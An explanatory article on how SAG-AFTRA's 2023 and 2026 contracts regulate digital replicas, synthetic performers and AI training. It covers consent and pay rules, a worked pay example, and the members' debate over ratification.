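The actors' contract lets a studio copy a performer digitally, but the studio usually needs the performer's consent and must pay for the days the performer would otherwise have worked. The best-paid actors have no such guarantee and must negotiate their own terms. For characters generated entirely by AI, the 2023 contract required studios only to notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain with it. A new contract, in force since 1 July 2026, strengthened both sets of rules.

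### What the 2023 contract covers

SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) has different rules for five uses of digital technology. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Employment-based replica | A copy of a performer's voice or likeness that a studio makes in connection with a job, with the performer's physical participation, to show a performance they never gave | A studio scans an actor and puts the scan in a new scene |
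| Background actor replica | The equivalent for an extra | A studio scans an extra and adds the scan to another street scene |
| Independently created replica | A recognisable copy of a performer, playing a character in a production that has not hired them for the role | A studio builds a young version of a star from old films |
| Digital alteration | A change to a performance that the actor has already recorded | A studio turns an actor's frightened expression into a laugh |
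| Synthetic performer | A human-looking character that resembles no identifiable performer and has no human voice | AI generates a shopkeeper |

Most of these rules took effect in March 2024, about three months after members ratified the contract. Studios agreed to follow them before then where feasible.

### When a studio needs consent

A studio must give a performer 48 hours' notice before scanning them, or give notice on hiring if there is less time. It needs the performer's consent both to make the replica and to use it in material the performer did not record. The performer must sign or initial the consent separately, so a studio can't rely on a line in its standard terms.

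Consent to a use must include a "reasonably specific description" of it. The contract doesn't define the phrase, and some members worried that studios would be allowed to use vague descriptions. SAG-AFTRA replied in its *FAQs on AI* that it was confident an arbitrator would insist on a specific one.

A studio can get consent to use a performer's digital replica in the current production through the performer's employment contract. To use the replica in a different production, it must ask again when it plans that use and negotiate a fee. The main exception is for a set of projects that the studio identifies in advance, such as a trilogy. The studio can ask for consent to all of them when it hires the performer, but it must describe how it will use the replica in each one, and the performer must also work on the later projects or have died by then.

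This exception doesn't cover extras, so a studio can never get their consent for other productions when it hires them. The final contract therefore rules out the unlimited reuse of scans that the union had accused the studios of wanting.

An independently created replica also requires written consent and a description of the use. The terms exempt uses that the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, would protect, such as satire and some docudramas.

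An actor's consent continues after death unless the actor explicitly limited it in writing. If a studio needs consent for an actor who has already died, it must ask whoever controls the actor's rights, or the union if it can't find that person. The union defended this role by pointing out that the law gives actors little protection after death, even in California. It had demanded consent for dead actors in the last days of the talks, so the requirement was a clear gain.

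The exemptions for changes within a production are much broader. A studio needs no consent if the scene stays "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". It can also make changes for purposes such as make-up, timing, continuity, age ratings or "an adjustment in dialogue". It could use a replica to dub an actor into another language, changing both voice and lip movements. The replica rules don't cover stunts too dangerous for a person, scenes where nobody could recognise the performer, or "tiling", which means duplicating footage of extras to make a crowd look bigger.

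The studios had a reasonable case for many of these exemptions. According to the contract, they had altered performances digitally for years, and asking an actor to approve every correction would slow down editing. But the union tells members in its FAQs that the exceptions to consent are "very limited". That fairly describes the rules on using a replica in another production, but not the rules on editing, because their list of exceptions ends with "other similar purposes".

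### How the pay rules work

Time spent on a scan counts as work time. If a studio scans a performer on a day when they have no other work, it owes a full day's pay at their usual daily rate, or the contract minimum if that is higher. It can pay half a day for a session of up to four hours if it chose the date to suit the performer.

When the replica appears in the same production, the studio must estimate how many days the performer would have needed to play those scenes. The estimate must be made in good faith and use objective criteria. The studio then pays the performer's daily rate, or the minimum if higher, for each day. It can ignore overtime and breaks, so a performer might have earned more by acting the scenes in person.

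The studio owes nothing extra if the performer's existing fee would have covered the additional days, or if the performer was already in the scene. In the contract's example, a studio films an actor in the front seat of a car and uses a replica to move them to the back seat. The entertainment lawyer Tara Aaron-Stelluto suggested in Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA's New AI Regulations* that the exemption could also cover a whole second role. Seth Rogen plays both a grandfather and his grandson in *An American Pickle*. If one of them had been a replica in the same scene as the real Rogen, she said, the studio would have owed him no additional pay.

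The fee for a different production is negotiable, with the day performer rate as the minimum. The 2023 contract set no minimum for an independently created replica, although any payment had to come with pension and health contributions. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, a guide for members, presents this as a freedom for performers to decide the least they will accept, but that freedom is worth more to a star than to a little-known actor.

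Extras get less, because the pay for the scan also covers use of the replica as an extra in the same production. But the studio can't use the replica to avoid hiring that person, or to replace the extras it must hire under the contract. If it puts the replica in a principal role, it must pay at least a principal performer's minimum for each day the role would have taken. If the studio alters an extra's lips so that the extra appears to speak lines, it must pay the day performer rate.

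The performer earns residuals for a digital replica's scenes if they stay in the finished production and would have earned residuals had the performer played them in person. Where a residual formula depends on time worked and salary, the replica's days and pay count towards the total. If the performer's only remaining scenes are the replica's, the performer gets a day performer's share. In 2023, these rules did not cover independently created replicas.

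### A worked example

The minimum for a day performer was $1,246 in the last year of the 2023 contract, according to AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026). Suppose a studio scans a performer who earns this minimum, on a day when the performer does no other work. The studio then uses the replica in new scenes that would have taken the performer three days, and later in a second film.

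| Work | Calculation | Minimum pay |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | 1 × $1,246 | $1,246 |
| Replica in the first film | 3 × $1,246 | $3,738 |
| Replica in the second film | At least the day rate | $1,246 |
| Total before residuals | | $6,230 |

At the rate that applies from July 2026, $1,283, the total is $6,415.

The figure for the second film is the least certain. The contract sets the day rate as the minimum for bargaining but, unlike for the first film, doesn't require the studio to count days. But it refers to the "minimum wages" in any union contract that covers the new work, so the union could argue that three days' worth of scenes should cost at least three days' pay. The performer can also refuse the second film.

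A performer who normally earns $3,000 a day would get $12,000 for the scan and the first film. The minimum for the second film would still be $1,246, so this performer would depend much more on negotiation.

A replica won't necessarily save a studio money on wages. At minimum rates, four days of replica work cost $4,984, while hiring a performer for a week cost $4,326. The studio is more likely to save money by not having to bring the actor, the crew and the set together again. But if it has already hired the performer for the week, the replica's extra days may cost it nothing.

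For the best-paid actors, who work under Schedule F, every figure in the example could be zero. The Schedule F threshold for a film rose to $80,000 in late 2024, according to SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023). The contract requires no extra payment for scanning these actors or for using the replica, even in another film. They can still refuse consent to the second film unless the studio pays what they ask, and that right may be nearly all the protection a famous actor needs.

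### The ratification debate

TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections* reports that the union's national board approved the deal with 86% of the vote. Screen Daily reported that nine board members voted against it, including the actor Matthew Modine, who had run for union president in the previous two elections. The actor Justine Bateman said repeatedly that the AI protections did not go far enough. The union published the full 129-page text on 24 November, ten days after voting opened, because some members wanted to read more than the summary. Members still ratified the contract, with 78% in favour.

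Modine's main objection was that studios could make consent to AI a condition of getting a job. "Consent means surrendering your physical and vocal identity to an employer," he wrote. The union largely conceded that point. When members asked whether a producer could refuse to hire them for declining a scan, the union answered in its FAQs, "The short answer is yes." It added that studios had already been requiring scans as a condition of employment, sometimes without telling actors until they were on set, and that actors would now know in advance.

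Modine was right that an actor who needs the work may have little choice about being scanned. But he overstated what the actor gives up, because a studio generally can't make the job depend on consent to use the replica in other productions. The actor can refuse those uses later without losing the original job.

Members also asked what would stop producers from replacing all actors with generative AI. The 2023 contract required a studio to notify the union before using a synthetic performer in a human role that an actor would otherwise have played, and to bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any". The union replied that without this language studios could have used synthetic performers freely. It also said that federal labour law limits which subjects a union can insist on bargaining over. A ban on synthetic performers, it added, could have unintended consequences because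 the union can't control companies outside its contracts.

The duty to notify the union about a synthetic performer gives it some protection, but not a veto. One of the union's FAQs includes a question about who will get paid "if the union grants consent", although the contract doesn't require its consent. The words "if any" in the contract also allow bargaining to end without a payment. A synthetic performer by definition has no human voice, so a studio could avoid the duty to notify by generating a face and hiring someone to voice it, though it would still have to employ the voice actor under the contract.

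The contract requires a performer's consent when a studio names them in an AI prompt to copy a recognisable feature, such as their eyes. *Digital Replicas 101* describes the rule as covering prompts with a performer's name "or" facial feature, but the contract's wording is "name and facial feature". A studio that described an actor's eyes in detail without naming the actor might therefore fall outside the rule.

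Performers can take violations to arbitration but can win only money, so an arbitrator can't order a studio to remove a replica from a film. On training AI with actors' performances, the studios agreed only to meet the union regularly and discuss payment, "if any". The union told members that it couldn't get a ban on such training in that round of bargaining and that no other guild had won one.

### What changed in the 2026 contract

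The 2023 contract ran until 30 June 2026. The two sides negotiated its replacement, which lasts until 30 June 2030, without a strike. Members ratified it on 4 June with 91.42% in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Only about 19% of eligible members voted, according to Dalton's Associated Press report, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026).

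The most detailed account of the AI terms is the *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), which the Association of Talent Agents, a trade group, published before the vote. The summary presents the terms as changes to the existing rules, so the rest of the 2023 rules presumably still apply in late 2026.

| Subject | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for an independently created replica | Negotiable, with no minimum | At least the day performer rate, plus residuals where a human performance would earn them |
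| Using a replica to dub into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from 1 July 2027 |
| Using a replica during a strike | Allowed if the performer had already consented | Not allowed if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work |
| Reason for a scan | None required | Studio must have a business reason but need not volunteer it |
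| Security | No specific rule | Studio must limit access and take reasonable precautions |
| Transferring a replica to another company | No specific rule | Original studio stays responsible unless the union approves the new owner |

The dubbing rule reverses one of the broadest exemptions, but studios can still dub with a replica without consent on anything that starts filming before July 2027. The strike rule fixes a weakness the union had acknowledged. SAG-AFTRA told members in a 2024 bulletin, *A.I. Digital Replicas*, that a studio could keep using a replica during a strike to the extent the performer had agreed beforehand.

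The 2026 contract also covers replicas that a studio makes from ordinary footage without a scan. The 2023 definition of an employment-based replica required the performer's "physical participation", and a replica counted as independently created only if the production hadn't hired the performer for the role. A studio that built a replica from footage of an actor in its current film could have argued that neither set of rules applied. The union had already told members in a 2024 bulletin that any replica made in connection with a production was employment-based, and the new contract makes that explicit.

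Another change narrows the exemption for scenes that remain substantially "as scripted". The studio must now have given the performer the script by the last day they performed the scene, so it can't justify an alteration by rewriting the script afterwards. Studios also can't use a replica to show a child nude or in simulated sexual activity.

The actors' rule on AI training is much the same as the writers', but it applies to recorded performances. The union has a right to be notified of some licences and to discuss them, but performers have no right to payment or consent.

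The changes on synthetic performers go further. Studios agreed they do not intend to use one in a human role that a person would otherwise play unless it adds "significant additional value" to the production. They must also show that it adds such value compared with a digital replica of a real performer. If a studio breaks these commitments, the union can seek damages greater than what an actor would have been paid.

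Before the talks, people in the industry expected the union to ask for a simpler rule, under which a studio using a synthetic performer would pay the equivalent of an actor's wages into a fund. They called it the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* cites two studio sources who said the AMPTP would not accept the idea because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. That is a reason not to set a price yet, but the studios' reluctance to write rules for new technology had also contributed to the deadlock in 2023.

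The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's sources. Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argued that the uncertainty would deter studios, since an arbitrator might rule against them. He said there was very little difference between what a replica and a synthetic performer could do. If he is right, few uses would pass the test. But a studio might argue that lower costs or greater creative freedom count as value, and the contract leaves that to an arbitrator. The definition of a synthetic performer still excludes characters with a human voice, so a studio may be able to avoid the test by hiring a voice actor.
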